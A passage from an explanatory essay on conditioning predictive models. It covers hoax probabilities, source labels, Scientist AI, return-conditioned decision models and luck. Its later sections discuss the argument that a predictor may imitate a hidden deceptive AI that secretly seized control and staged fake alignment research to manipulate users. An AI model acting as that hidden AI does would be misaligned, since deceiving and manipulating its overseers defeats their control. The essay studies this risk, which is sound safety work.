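The ceiling changes only if h changes. Gunn and colleagues give another example, software that checks whether a large number is prime, which matters for encryption. Each round of the usual test has at most a one in four chance of passing a non-prime number, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to at most 2^-128. But a memory error might change the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of such an error at about 2.6 × 10^-13 for code that stays in memory for a month. From about the 21st round onwards, the memory error is the larger risk, and extra rounds barely reduce the total. Memory that checks itself for errors greatly reduces the risk without extra rounds.

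For the textbook, the equivalent of better memory is evidence that a hoaxer would find hard to obtain. The ceiling assumed that the hoaxer could add endorsements without difficulty. Suppose instead that each new endorsement comes from a source the hoaxer could fake only half the time. Seven of these bring h below one in a million, and the book becomes slightly more likely than not. Price's argument therefore works again if no single hoax can reach every witness, although one rival explanation, an AI able to fake all the endorsements, might still do so.

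Signed testimonials look like the best evidence of this kind. A cryptographic signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. To fake one, a hoaxer would have to steal a researcher's key or recruit the researcher. But a valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed, and researchers can be wrong or take part in a hoax.

A more basic problem for the prompt's author is that even honest users don't have the researchers' keys. An invalid signature is worse than none, because genuine testimonials don't carry them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest leaving out whatever nobody can fake, so that the predictor has to average over the possibilities. They worry, though, that the predictor might recognise a prompt from the gap itself. Many things are easier to check than to produce, such as the prime factors of a large number, and a prompt's author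 would have to avoid them all. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably hide from a capable model that it is being prompted. They have more hope for models that recognise a prompt but still predict what would follow if the same text had come through the camera.

### What source and date labels add

A label added by the developers could lower h in a way that the author's own words cannot. Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting each training document's web address and date, set between special markers, at random points in the text. A hoaxer controls what the post contains but not the label, which the developers' software adds. A predictor trained on such data can learn that the labels are reliable evidence of where and when a text appeared.

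Suppose that a prompt's label gives the Alignment Forum's address and an ordinary day in October. If a real textbook would certainly appear there on that day, but only one hoax in a hundred would, the label lowers h from one in ten thousand to one in a million. The book's probability then rises from about 1 percent to about 50 percent, which no number of endorsements that a hoaxer could fake would achieve. An accurate label can't raise it further, because the remaining hoaxes also appeared on the Alignment Forum in October, so the label fits them as well as it fits the book.

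The label in a prompt is also false, since the user typed it. Hubinger and colleagues think this may be harmless, provided that developers keep false labels out of the training data and make this commitment as obvious to the model as they can. The predictor should then assume that the data-collection software wrote every label. However, it might have learned to predict any text that resembles its training data, prompts included, in which case a label is as easy to fake as any other line of text. Hubinger and colleagues describe labels as helpful but "not bulletproof".

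Dates in the body of a text are weaker evidence still, and may even count against its authenticity. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. They concluded, with little confidence, that the model took text from the future to be fiction. If so, a prompt for a textbook from 2030 would have raised the probability of fiction, the explanation its author wanted to exclude.

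### Taking the claim itself as given

Endorsements would be unnecessary if a predictor could condition on the textbook being real. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system that might allow this, called Scientist AI. It would estimate whether a statement is true, rather than whether someone would make it. If the training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system observes only that somebody wrote it. Whether it is true is a hidden variable, like the diamond behind the camera image. One part of the system proposes causal theories to explain the data, giving more weight to those that are short and fit well. The other part uses those theories to assign probabilities to answers.

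*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal way to keep reports and facts apart. Every training record must be marked as one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that was run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source asserted something at a given place and time. Most ordinary text counts as a communication act by default. For example, the system would learn from the Flat Earth Society's website that the Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, not that the Earth actually does. When a record contains a claim, the system must also consider the truth of that claim as one possible cause of the record.

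A user could give the system the twenty endorsements as communication acts and ask how probable it is that the textbook is real. On the earlier figures, an ideal answer would be about 1 percent. An ordinary language model would continue the text, and the user would have to guess from the result whether the model had inferred a hoax. The user could also condition on the textbook being real. Bengio and colleagues define the probability of one statement given the truth of another whenever the second statement and the training data together have a probability above zero, so one in a million is enough. This condition rules out the hoax, which requires the claim that the textbook is real to be false.

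No one yet knows whether a trained system would keep the two kinds of statement apart. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for sorting the records but give no finished method. The more serious risk is that the system might learn to read "the textbook is real" as something like "reliable sources would agree that the textbook is real", which would also be true of a good enough hoax. Bengio and colleagues argue that training should discourage this reading because it would fit badly with the other evidence, including measurements, contradictions and paraphrases. They present this as a premise that needs testing, for instance by comparing the system's answers to factual and reported versions of the same claim.

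Even a perfect separation would remove only the rival explanations in which the claim is false. Conditioning on Gloria Stewart having really made 9,410 correct guesses would rule out altered score sheets but not the little mirror. Similarly, a system that takes an improbable textbook as given must still infer who wrote it. Suppose the textbook has a prior probability of one in a million, made up of a one-in-ten-million chance that well-known researchers finish it in public and a nine-in-ten-million chance that a secretive group has been working on it for years. Given the book, the secretive group has a probability of 90 percent. The well-known researchers, whom the user may have had in mind, have a probability of only 10 percent, although nobody has faked anything.

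A predictor may also interpret a statement's words differently because the statement is improbable. If a user conditions on "a valid solution to the alignment problem exists", the intended reading may have a probability of one in a million, while a looser reading, that somebody solves a simplified version of the problem, has one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues want the system to remain uncertain between readings if the wording is ambiguous. In that case, it would favor the looser reading by a thousand to one unless the wording made the intended one much more plausible from the start.

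With a causal model, one can avoid inferring strange causes by intervening instead of conditioning. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves everything that came before it unchanged. Bengio and colleagues treat the system's own published answers as interventions, so publishing a forecast can change the system's probabilities for later events but not for earlier ones. If a user could intervene to make the textbook exist, the system would not infer a secretive group, but it would also have no author from whom to infer the book's contents. Intervening earlier, for instance by giving a thousand researchers ten years of funding, avoids this problem because the system can predict forwards from an ordinary past. It would then predict what those researchers would most probably achieve, which may well not include a definitive textbook.

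## Asking a decision model for a record score

Conditioning on a good result is different from causing one, and researchers who train models to play games have studied the difference closely. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that earn a high score, traditionally by estimating how much each action is worth. Around 2019, researchers began to propose instead training a model on records of past play to predict each action from the situation and the score that followed. To get good play, they would then give the model a high score as the one that would follow, and carry out the action it predicted.

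Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, treated the score as a command, such as "get so much reward within so much time". He suggested, as one option, asking for twice the most reward the system had ever earned. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) explained that even bad play is useful for training, because a game that ended with a low score is a perfect example of how to get that score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built the best-known version from the same kind of neural network as a language model. It takes in the score still to be earned, the situation and the earlier moves, and predicts the next move. They reported that on Atari video games and simulated control tasks, it matched or beat leading methods of learning from fixed records.

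A decision model predicts actions conditional on a requested score. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) wrote out what such a model learns from unlimited data. It gives each action a probability equal to the share of recorded players who chose it, multiplied by the chance of the requested score after that action and divided by the chance of that score overall. This is Bayes' rule, with the habits of the recorded players as the prior.

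### How a high score selects for luck

Suppose a game offers two actions. The safe one always scores 1. The gamble scores 5 one time in ten and -15 otherwise, so it averages -13. The records contain 1,000 rounds: 500 safe rounds that scored 1, 50 gambles that scored 5, and 450 gambles that scored -15.

Only gamblers scored 5 in the records, so a model asked for a score of 5 gambles every time and loses 13 on average. It correctly predicts that a player who scored 5 had gambled. But the request leaves out the 450 players who gambled and lost, and the model is no more likely to be among the winners than any other gambler, of whom only 50 won. A million more records would not change its answer. A user who asked for a score of 1 would get safe play, but would have to know in advance that 1 is the highest score a player can guarantee.

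Skill can also produce a high score. Suppose that one recorded round in a thousand came from an expert who knew a move that always pays 5, while half of all rounds were still gambles. In 100,000 rounds, the expert would score 5 in 100 of them and lucky gamblers in 5,000. Luck is therefore fifty times more probable than skill, even though expert play is the more ordinary explanation. When asked for a 5, the model plays the expert's move only about 2 percent of the time. Skill would become more probable than luck only if experts played more than one round in twenty, so the improbability floor is 5 percent.

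Over several rounds, the model can become more likely to gamble after a loss, because Decision Transformer subtracts each reward from the requested score as it goes. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the user asks for 14. Nearly all recorded totals of 14 came from nine safe rounds and one winning gamble, so the model gambles in the first round about one time in ten. If it loses 15, it needs 29 from the other nine rounds, which is possible only with five winning gambles and four safe rounds. Its probability of gambling in the next round rises to five in nine, although the chance of winning five gambles in a row is only one in 100,000.

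### The experiments of Paster, McIlraith and Ba

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested this on three games in which chance matters. They argued that the problem had gone unnoticed because most benchmarks were deterministic or nearly so, with the same actions almost always leading to the same result.

The simplest game had three actions, which a random player had chosen equally often. One always scored 1. The other two were gambles with negative average scores, and one of them scored 1 half the time but averaged -2.5. When asked for a score of 1, which the first action guaranteed, the model still chose this gamble a third of the time and averaged -0.17.

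The other two games were harder. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly, except that one time in five it failed to play in the rightmost column when it should have. Half of the recorded games came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that played only in that column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the player scored 1 for building a tile worth 128 and nothing otherwise.

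Paster and colleagues proposed a fix called ESPER, which replaces each game's score with an average that luck does not affect. One neural network sorts the recorded games into groups, and another predicts what the game will do next, given the group. The first network is trained to form groups that describe the player's actions well but do not help the second network's predictions. A group of only winning gambles would make the next event easy to predict, so the first network must put winning and losing gambles together. ESPER then labels every game with its group's average score and trains the decision model on those labels. In the two-action game, winning and losing gambles both get the label -13. The highest label left to ask for is 1, and asking for it leads to safe play.

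The table gives each method's best average score. The maximum is 1 in every game. Conservative Q-Learning is a conventional method that estimates the value of each action.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | -0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 for Connect Four is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Paster and colleagues write that the score-conditioned model could not average more than 0.2, and a version with a simpler network got 0.24. The 2048 result is clearer. The score-conditioned model did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5 percent of them, so its failure is not due to a lack of examples. On deterministic robot simulations, ESPER performed about as well as Decision Transformer, as expected when there is no luck to remove.

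They also proved that a model of this kind can reliably produce a requested outcome only if learning the outcome would tell an observer nothing about how the game's chance events turned out. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, found an error in the original proof. Paster and colleagues corrected it, and the guarantee now requires the model to remember the whole history of the game. Yang and colleagues also objected that two different ways of playing can have the same average score, in which case ESPER's model would blend them. Their method gives each way of playing a learned code, from which training removes information about chance events. It then picks the best code using a separate estimate of the average score. In their example, one action gives 100 points one time in a hundred and another always gives 10, and their method chooses the second.

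### When the method works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the model will come close to the requested score if three conditions hold. The requested score must turn up often enough in the records, the game must be nearly deterministic, and the request must go down by each reward as the player receives it. If each step pays between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

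where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is how often the requested score occurs in the records, and H is the number of steps. In a one-step game with ε = 0.001, a score that one player in ten achieved gives a shortfall of at most 0.012. For a score that one player in 10,000 achieved, the limit is about 10, which guarantees nothing, since no shortfall can be more than 1. The rarer the requested score is compared with the game's flukes, the more likely it is that the players who got it were lucky.

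A decision model asked for the best possible score plays perfectly if the game is fully deterministic and that score appears in the records. Otherwise, choosing a better request may not help. In one example, the good action wins 99 percent of the time and the bad action 1 percent, but only one recorded player in a hundred chose the good action. Winners are then equally likely to have chosen either action, so a model asked for a win picks the bad one half the time.

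Even in a game without randomness, the recorded players' habits can lead the model away from the better choice. In another of their examples, the player first chooses between two branches. The good branch gives 1 point per step as long as the player keeps choosing the right action, which recorded players did one time in ten. The poor branch gives half a point per step, and its players chose the right action half the time. Scoring 5 points takes five right actions in a row on the good branch, a 1 in 100,000 chance, and ten on the poor branch, a 1 in 1,024 chance. A request for 5 points therefore leads the model to the poor branch about 98 times out of 99. Only a request for a score that the poor branch can't reach rules it out, and in a 20-step game fewer than one record in ten billion has such a score.

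Conventional methods avoid this problem because they estimate the value of each step separately, so they can combine good steps from different games. In experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, these methods beat the score-conditioned ones on most datasets, especially in mazes where the recorded players had wandered at random. Decision Transformer did better with a small set of skilled human demonstrations.

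### Where the question stands

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that asking a decision model for a high score favours actions with a good best case over those with a good average. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of Decision Transformer generally still set the initial request above the highest score theoretically possible, although requests that are too high or too low make it play worse. An ideal predictor has no defined answer to an impossible request, so a trained network's response depends on how it extrapolates.

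Opponents are another source of luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high score may only mean that the opponent in the recorded game was weak. An earlier method replaced each score with the one a player could secure against the strongest possible opponent, but its estimates are accurate only if the game itself involves no chance.

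Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that if each game either succeeds or fails, and the aim is to succeed as often as possible, copying the actions of successful players never lowers the success rate. Luck does no harm in this case, because actions gain weight in proportion to how often they succeed, which is what the user wants to maximise. Luck can do harm when the user wants a good average but conditions on something else, such as a record score.

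Russo also showed how to turn scores into successes without changing the aim, by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 and treating each as the probability that the game counts as a success. In the two-action game, the safe round becomes 0.8, a win 1 and a loss 0, so a gamble succeeds one time in ten. If the recorded players chose both actions equally often, a model conditioned on success plays safe eight times out of nine. Its average score is about -0.6, compared with -6 for the recorded players and -13 for a model asked to score 5.

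This method is safe but can be very slow. If one action succeeds 49.5 percent of the time and another 50.5 percent, conditioning on success raises the overall rate from 50 percent to only 50.005 percent. Practitioners therefore often count only games above some high score as successes. Russo examined this with 100 actions, of which one reliably averages 0.9 and the other 99 average 0.5 but tend to give extreme results. Suppose the 99 all have a volatility in the middle of the range he used. Conditioning on rescaled success raises the good action's share of the records from 1 percent to 1.8 percent, and conditioning on a score above 0.8 raises it to 3 percent. Conditioning on a score above 0.99 lowers it to about 0.24 percent, because a volatile action exceeds 0.99 about four times as often as the good one. *A normative theory of luck* makes a similar argument about firms, whose best performers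 may on average have less merit than those just below them.

Russo's guarantee applies to exact conditioning with unlimited data. He leaves open how far it holds in real training, where models are approximate and data is finite.

### Predictors that act on their own predictions

A predictor that chooses actions also wrongly models itself as one of the players in its records. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms of this error.

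One form of this problem occurs when the recorded players knew something that the records leave out. Imagine a trader who always knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. A model trained on the trades, but not on the trader's knowledge, learns that a profit follows every purchase and every sale. When the model trades on its own, it buys or sells at random and still predicts a profit, because a purchase in its data was good evidence that the price was about to rise, while its own purchases are not. Douglas and colleagues give a language example, in which a model that is unsure who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell" and then continues as if Maxwell were the author.

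They tested this with a padlock that had 15 switches. The recorded experts knew the whole code, but the correct settings of five switches changed in every game, so the model could not learn them. After setting those switches, it still predicted that the lock would open. Further training on the model's own attempts, with failures marked as such, reduced their measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, because it learned that it was guessing but still had no way to learn the code.

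The other form concerns what the player will do later. In a game of three rounds, the player picks a heart or a diamond each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round gives a 50 percent chance of winning whatever follows, and everything else loses. If the recorded players chose at random, only a quarter of those who started with a diamond won, because the rest picked a heart later. A third of the winners therefore started with a diamond, and a model conditioned on winning does so a third of the time. When it does, it always wins, because it plays two more diamonds, as every winner who started that way did. It still starts with a heart more often, because its first choice reflects how rarely the recorded players won after starting with a diamond.

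Retraining on the model's own winning games fixes this. The odds of starting with a diamond begin at one to two and double with each round of retraining. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly conditioning on success in this way eventually leads to the best possible play, provided the model begins with some chance of taking every action. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model conditioned on winning from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

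### What applies to text

A language model conditioned on a report of success has the same problem with luck. Suppose a prompt describes an investment fund that tripled its money in a year and asks for its strategy. Most funds that do this took large risks that happened to pay off, so an accurate continuation describes a strategy that would usually lose. The problem can be worse if unsuccessful investors write less about their methods, because the training text then leaves out many of the losing gambles.

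Training on human preferences raises a similar issue. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the methods that turn language models into assistants can be read as large-scale conditioning on outcomes that people prefer. Russo notes that writing text is deterministic in one respect, because each word the model picks is added to the page. Conditioning on a good outcome therefore can't select for lucky events in the environment. Luck can still enter through the judge, since a high rating may mean that the answer is good or that the rating is wrong. Which is more likely depends on how often large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies training that rewards high ratings while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. If very large errors are common enough, some models can get arbitrarily high ratings without being any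 more useful than before. In the rating systems the paper measured, very large errors appeared to be rarer than that.

Luck is a much easier rival explanation to deal with than a hoax. The game determines luck's spoofing probability, which is one in ten in the two-action example, and anyone with the rules or enough records can calculate it. For a hoax, that probability has to be a guess. The game computes the score, so a recorded 5 was actually scored, but a prompt can report a result that nobody obtained.

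The repairs depend on these differences. ESPER can identify a lucky win because the records also include people who took the same gamble and lost. Text rarely allows this comparison for fraud, because a successful forgery looks like an honest report and few people publish failed forgeries. Asking for less still helps in both cases. A request for 1 excluded the gamble that pays 5, and a predictor is less likely to infer that a modest claim was made up.

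## A solution to a hard problem that appears overnight

People who want a predictor's help with a hard problem usually make an ambitious claim in the prompt. The main example in the literature of 2022 and 2023 is a prompt in which somebody has published a full solution to the AI alignment problem, either today or within a year. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) describes how a user might set this up. The user writes press statements, news articles and research papers of the kind that would exist if the world had suddenly agreed to work on alignment. The prompt ends with the title of a paper, such as an overview of alignment research from 2020 to 2030, and the predictor writes the paper. A user can also condition on success directly, with a record of a published solution that several named researchers approved with high confidence.

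The ordinary explanation for a recorded solution is that people did the research, but a predictor will infer this only if it is the most likely way the record came about. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives the example of a prompt that describes somebody acquiring a lot of paperclips. The likely continuation is a trip to a shop, not an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, because shoppers are common. When the condition is less likely, the explanation may be one the user did not foresee. In another of the post's examples, borrowed from a novel, someone with a time machine arranges to receive a note from their future self with the password to a locked system. The note could contain the right password, but a note that reads "Do not mess with time" would also be consistent with the plan.

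### Why an AI might stage it

Hubinger and colleagues worry that the most likely source of a sudden solution is a deceptive AI that wrote it to manipulate whoever is querying the predictor. Lucassen and Hubinger illustrate this with a deliberately cartoonish story. In the world that the predictor infers, an AI has secretly taken control. It knows that in other possible worlds, where it does not exist, people use predictors to look for worlds in which researchers have solved alignment. It therefore has humans carry out fake alignment research for a thousand years, a small sacrifice for an AI with galaxies at its disposal. If users elsewhere read the results and build what they describe, they will build an AI that the hidden one designed.

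The hidden AI need not be certain that anyone is watching. It might suspect that it exists only inside a prediction, however real its surroundings seem. Some theories of rational choice would also lead it to act for the sake of other worlds. In a thought experiment called the counterfactual mugging, an agent pays after losing a coin toss because someone known to pay after losing would have received a prize for winning.

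The predictor can make this inference even if no one has built such an AI. It only has to understand that one could exist and give that some probability, as people who write about the subject already do. A sudden solution then raises that probability, because a hidden AI would be more likely than human researchers to produce one. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that we should expect predictors to imitate malign superintelligent AIs before any exist.

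They also argue that a poor imitation could do harm, and compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, although the researcher is only human. For planning purposes, they go further and assume that reading such output is always fatal. What a predictor would infer follows from arithmetic once the probabilities are known, but this assumption is a separate claim, and much harder to support for a predictor no cleverer than its users.

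### The 1:x update

Let x be the probability that the observation would occur without a hidden AI. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that a hidden AI would know what users were going to condition on and would arrange it with probability about 1. The likelihood ratio is then 1 to x in favour of the AI, and they call the resulting shift in the odds a 1:x update. In the formula for the vault, c is x and s is 1. The table starts from a prior probability of one in a thousand that a hidden AI exists.

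| Chance that people would produce the record (x) | Factor by which the odds shift toward the AI | People did it | A hidden AI staged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In the last row, a hidden AI becomes the most likely explanation for the record, although its prior probability has not increased. Out of a billion possible worlds, a million contain a hidden AI, and all of those contain the record. Of the remaining 999 million, only 999 contain the record.

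The improbability floor is therefore about one in a thousand here. In general, it is the prior odds of the AI multiplied by its spoofing probability. If that probability is 1, the predictor will more often than not write what the AI would write when the conditional is less likely than the hidden AI itself. With a prior of one in a thousand, a prompt can have about ten bits of improbability before the AI becomes the more likely explanation, and a one-in-a-million solution has about twenty.

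Adding evidence to the prompt does not lower the floor if the AI could have faked that evidence too, just as extra endorsements did not help against a hoaxer. Hubinger and colleagues note that the probability of an AI that faked everything stays essentially the same whatever the user conditions on, while the human explanation becomes less probable with each added condition.

### When the risk is worth taking

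A user might still choose to condition on an event whose probability is below the floor if the alternatives were bad enough. But Lucassen and Hubinger advise never conditioning on an event whose probability is less than the probability of a hidden AI multiplied by the probability of success by other means.

This follows from assuming that a solution written by people would always succeed and a staged one would always end in disaster. After the update, the odds that people wrote the solution are x divided by the prior odds of the AI, and these are also the odds that using the predictor succeeds. They are better than the odds of the alternative only if x is larger than the product in the rule.

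With a prior of one in a thousand, a user whose other plans have an even chance of success should require x to be at least one in a thousand, which is the improbability floor. If the other plans succeed nine times out of ten, x should be at least about nine in a thousand. If they succeed only one time in ten, the limit drops to about one in 9,000. At that limit, the predictor's solution would be staged nine times out of ten, which is as often as the user's other plans would fail. Lucassen and Hubinger did not recommend going near the limit, which would take extraordinary confidence in one's own forecasts.

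They also compared carrying out a plan with conditioning on its success and reading the result. Suppose that a plan works with probability c in reality, and that the predicted world has no hidden AI with probability n. Reading the result succeeds with probability nc / (nc + 1 - n), which is higher than c whenever c is less than 2 - 1/n. If c is 0.1 and n is 0.999, the chance of success rises from 10 percent to 99 percent. If n is 0.6, reading the result is better only for plans with less than a one in three chance of working, and if n is 0.5 or lower, it is never better. In 2022, Lucassen and Hubinger thought that prediction was probably still better for most plans.

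The 99 percent figure assumes a predictor far more capable than any that existed at the time. It would have to write out a correct solution whenever the people in its predicted world would have found one. The figure also applies only to plans whose benefits can be written down. This excludes plans such as signing a treaty or recruiting researchers, because predicting these does not make them happen in the real world.

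### The predictor's beliefs set the floor

The result depends on the predictor's own estimates of the probabilities of x and of the hidden AI, which its user may not share. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning on a disaster that would slow AI development, such as a nuclear war that researchers survive. With a prior of one in a thousand for the hidden AI, a user who put the war at one in a hundred would expect a 91 percent chance of a world without a hidden AI. But a predictor that had learned a great deal about international politics might put the war at one in 100,000, and its probability for an ordinary war would then be only about 1 percent.

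Disagreement about how likely a hidden AI is has the same effect. Hubinger and colleagues point out that because AI companies keep some of their work secret, uncertainty about what other laboratories have built could make this prior quite high. If the predictor gives a hidden AI a probability of one in twenty, and people would find the solution overnight one time in a hundred, then the probability that people found it is 16 percent instead of 91 percent.

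A user should be able to learn the probability a predictor assigns to a future event by asking it for a forecast. This is harder for a supposed present event that the predictor's evidence suggests did not happen. Lucassen and Hubinger's post ends with a list of open questions, including whether anyone can safely measure a predictor's prior for a hidden AI.

Allowing a year for the solution to appear, rather than requiring it now, gives people a better chance of solving the problem but also gives somebody time to build a dangerous AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a hidden AI is one in a thousand today and one in a hundred a year from now, while the chance of a human solution is one in a million today and one in 10,000 a year from now. The odds in favour of a staged solution fall from a thousand to one to about a hundred to one. If the chance of the AI reaches 30 percent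 after ten years and the chance of a human solution 5 percent, the odds fall to about nine to one. But if people have only a one in a thousand chance of solving the problem in those ten years, the odds would instead be more than 400 to one.

This leads to a difficulty that Hubinger and colleagues find especially awkward. If dangerous AIs are unlikely to appear, predicting the future is fairly safe, but the future was going to be fairly safe anyway. If they are likely to appear, the predictor is likely to imitate them. Unless users find conditionals that prevent this imitation even when dangerous AIs are likely, the method helps only in cases where it is not needed.

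Training the predictor only on old text could lower the probability it gives to a hidden AI. A model with data up to 2010 might put that probability at one in a billion. Then, even if it gave people only a one-in-a-million chance of solving the problem, it would attribute a solution to them 99.9 percent of the time. However, such a model would have less data to learn from, and it might give a full solution in 2010 far less than one chance in a million. Developers could instead remove the passages that make a hidden AI seem likely, but Lucassen and Hubinger warned that this might leave the model too weak to do useful research.

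### Whether the AI would know what to stage

In a later comment on the post, Adam Jermyn, a co-author of Hubinger's 2023 paper, noted how much depends on the hidden AI meeting the condition with a probability of about 1. If the AI has to guess which condition users will choose, and guesses correctly with probability p, the update is p:x, which could favour people. Hubinger and colleagues later made the same allowance in a footnote, lowering the floor in proportion to the spoofing probability.

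The table gives the probability that people produced the record, again with a prior of one in a thousand for the AI.

| Chance that people would produce the record | AI certain to stage it | AI stages it 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% | nearly certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% | nearly certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 50% | 99.9% |

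Jermyn suggested that users could deliberately lower p. They might think of ten equally good strategies and choose one at random, so that the AI would have at most a one-in-ten chance of guessing it. Or they might find a thousand weather patterns that would each push politics in a useful direction, and condition on one of them.

Lucassen replied with a small example. Suppose a helpful intervention has a one in four chance of happening anyway. Conditioning on it shifts the odds toward the AI by a factor of four. Now suppose there are four such interventions, only one of which can happen, and the one to condition on is chosen at random. The AI then has a one in four chance of matching the choice. This removes the shift but also the benefit, because one of the four was bound to happen without conditioning. If each has a one in eight chance instead, choosing at random shifts the odds by a factor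 of two, the same as conditioning on "one of the four happens", which has a probability of one half.

The example generalises to k mutually exclusive conditions, each of probability x. Choosing one at random gives odds of 1/k to x, or 1 to kx. The user would get the same odds by conditioning on at least one of them happening. If the conditions can all hold at once, the AI can arrange every one of them, so choosing at random gains nothing. Jermyn accepted the argument and concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that meets their needs. Lucassen agreed but wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomising, since more complicated cases might behave differently.

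The exchange settled what randomising can achieve, but not how large p is without it. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many malign AIs would have no interest in fooling people who run predictors, and argue that the danger remains as long as some would. Its size still depends on how many. Suppose that one hidden AI in ten would try to fool them, that one in ten of those would choose to stage a solution to alignment, and that one in ten of those would produce a record like the one in the prompt. The spoofing probability is then one in a thousand, and a one-in-a-million solution is as likely to come from people as from the AI.

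The strong form of the assumption also needs a limit. If a hidden AI could foresee a user's exact words, and cared about every sort of prompt, it would be the best explanation of any long text. A predictor would infer one even from a page-long recipe, because a page of ordinary prose has far more than ten bits of improbability. Lucassen and Hubinger assume only that the AI anticipates the criteria users choose. The AI is presumably no better than a human author at matching incidental wording, so the improbability of that wording cancels, as it did for the jumbled coin flips. The improbability of the claim itself remains, and an AI that knows what users want is better placed than a human author to produce such a claim.

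According to *The case for predictive models* (2024), the 2023 paper drew mostly positive reactions but little discussion. One commenter on the 2024 piece still considered a predictor that imitates a deceptive AI a huge problem if future systems resemble present ones. Another thought the paper's approach to safety made little sense.

### Mistakes, odd behaviour and unseen progress

The comparison between people and a hidden AI leaves out the most common reason anyone would announce a full solution, which is that they mistakenly believe they have one. A commenter on Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), an earlier post on the same proposal, pointed out that a laboratory might announce it had solved alignment because it had, or because everybody there merely believed so. Jermyn fully agreed.

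Suppose the chance that a respected group mistakenly claims a full solution this year is one in a hundred. The chance that people find a real one is one in a million, as before. A hidden AI has a prior of one in a thousand and, if it exists, a one in a hundred chance of staging this claim. The table compares a bare claim with one that has passed checks strict enough to stop all but one mistake in a million, which might include years of independent review. For simplicity, real and staged solutions always pass these checks.

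| Explanation | Weight | Share after a bare claim | Share after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Staged by a hidden AI | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Real solution by people | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 9% |

Given only the claim of a solution, the predictor infers an honest mistake, and the resulting paper would be disappointing but harmless. The checks rule out mistakes, which makes a hidden AI the leading explanation rather than a remote possibility. The hidden AI is still ten times as likely as a real solution, as it was before the checks. Gloria Stewart's score likewise made deception the leading explanation by ruling out chance.

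Even so, a hidden AI is not obviously a better explanation than unusual human behaviour. In the same discussion of Jermyn's post, one commenter considered a prompt about a world that had outlawed AI simulations but still studied alignment. Jermyn's side argued that a powerful religion that distrusted computers might explain such a world. The commenter thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over a few years earlier and was putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that somebody would simulate it. In reply, the commenter was asked why that should be more probable than humans happening to do something strange, given that a predictor's expectations come from the enormous amount of text it has read.

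The commenter reasoned that when a future is very unlikely given the present, more of its probability tends to come from other pasts, including pasts that already contained a hidden AI. This is correct, but other pasts can be harmless too. An AI that can stage anything explains every strange record equally well, while a particular human oddity, such as a computer-hating religion, explains only a few. But the AI's prior probability has to be spread over everything it might choose to do. Which of these matters more depends on the spoofing probability, so the disagreement is again about p.

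Hubinger and colleagues raise another harmless possibility in a footnote. A predictor might conclude from exceptionally good alignment research that the field is further along than expected. This would limit how improbable a solution could seem, and so how strange the predictor's explanation could become.

Suppose, in the same example, there is a one in 10,000 chance that some research programme is far ahead of the public record, and that such a programme would have a one in ten chance of publishing a full solution this year. This adds one in 100,000 to the probability of the human explanation, ten times as much as all the other ways people might succeed. After the checks, the probability that people found the solution is now about 52 percent, up from 9 percent. If the AI were certain to stage the claim, however, that probability would still be only about 1 percent.

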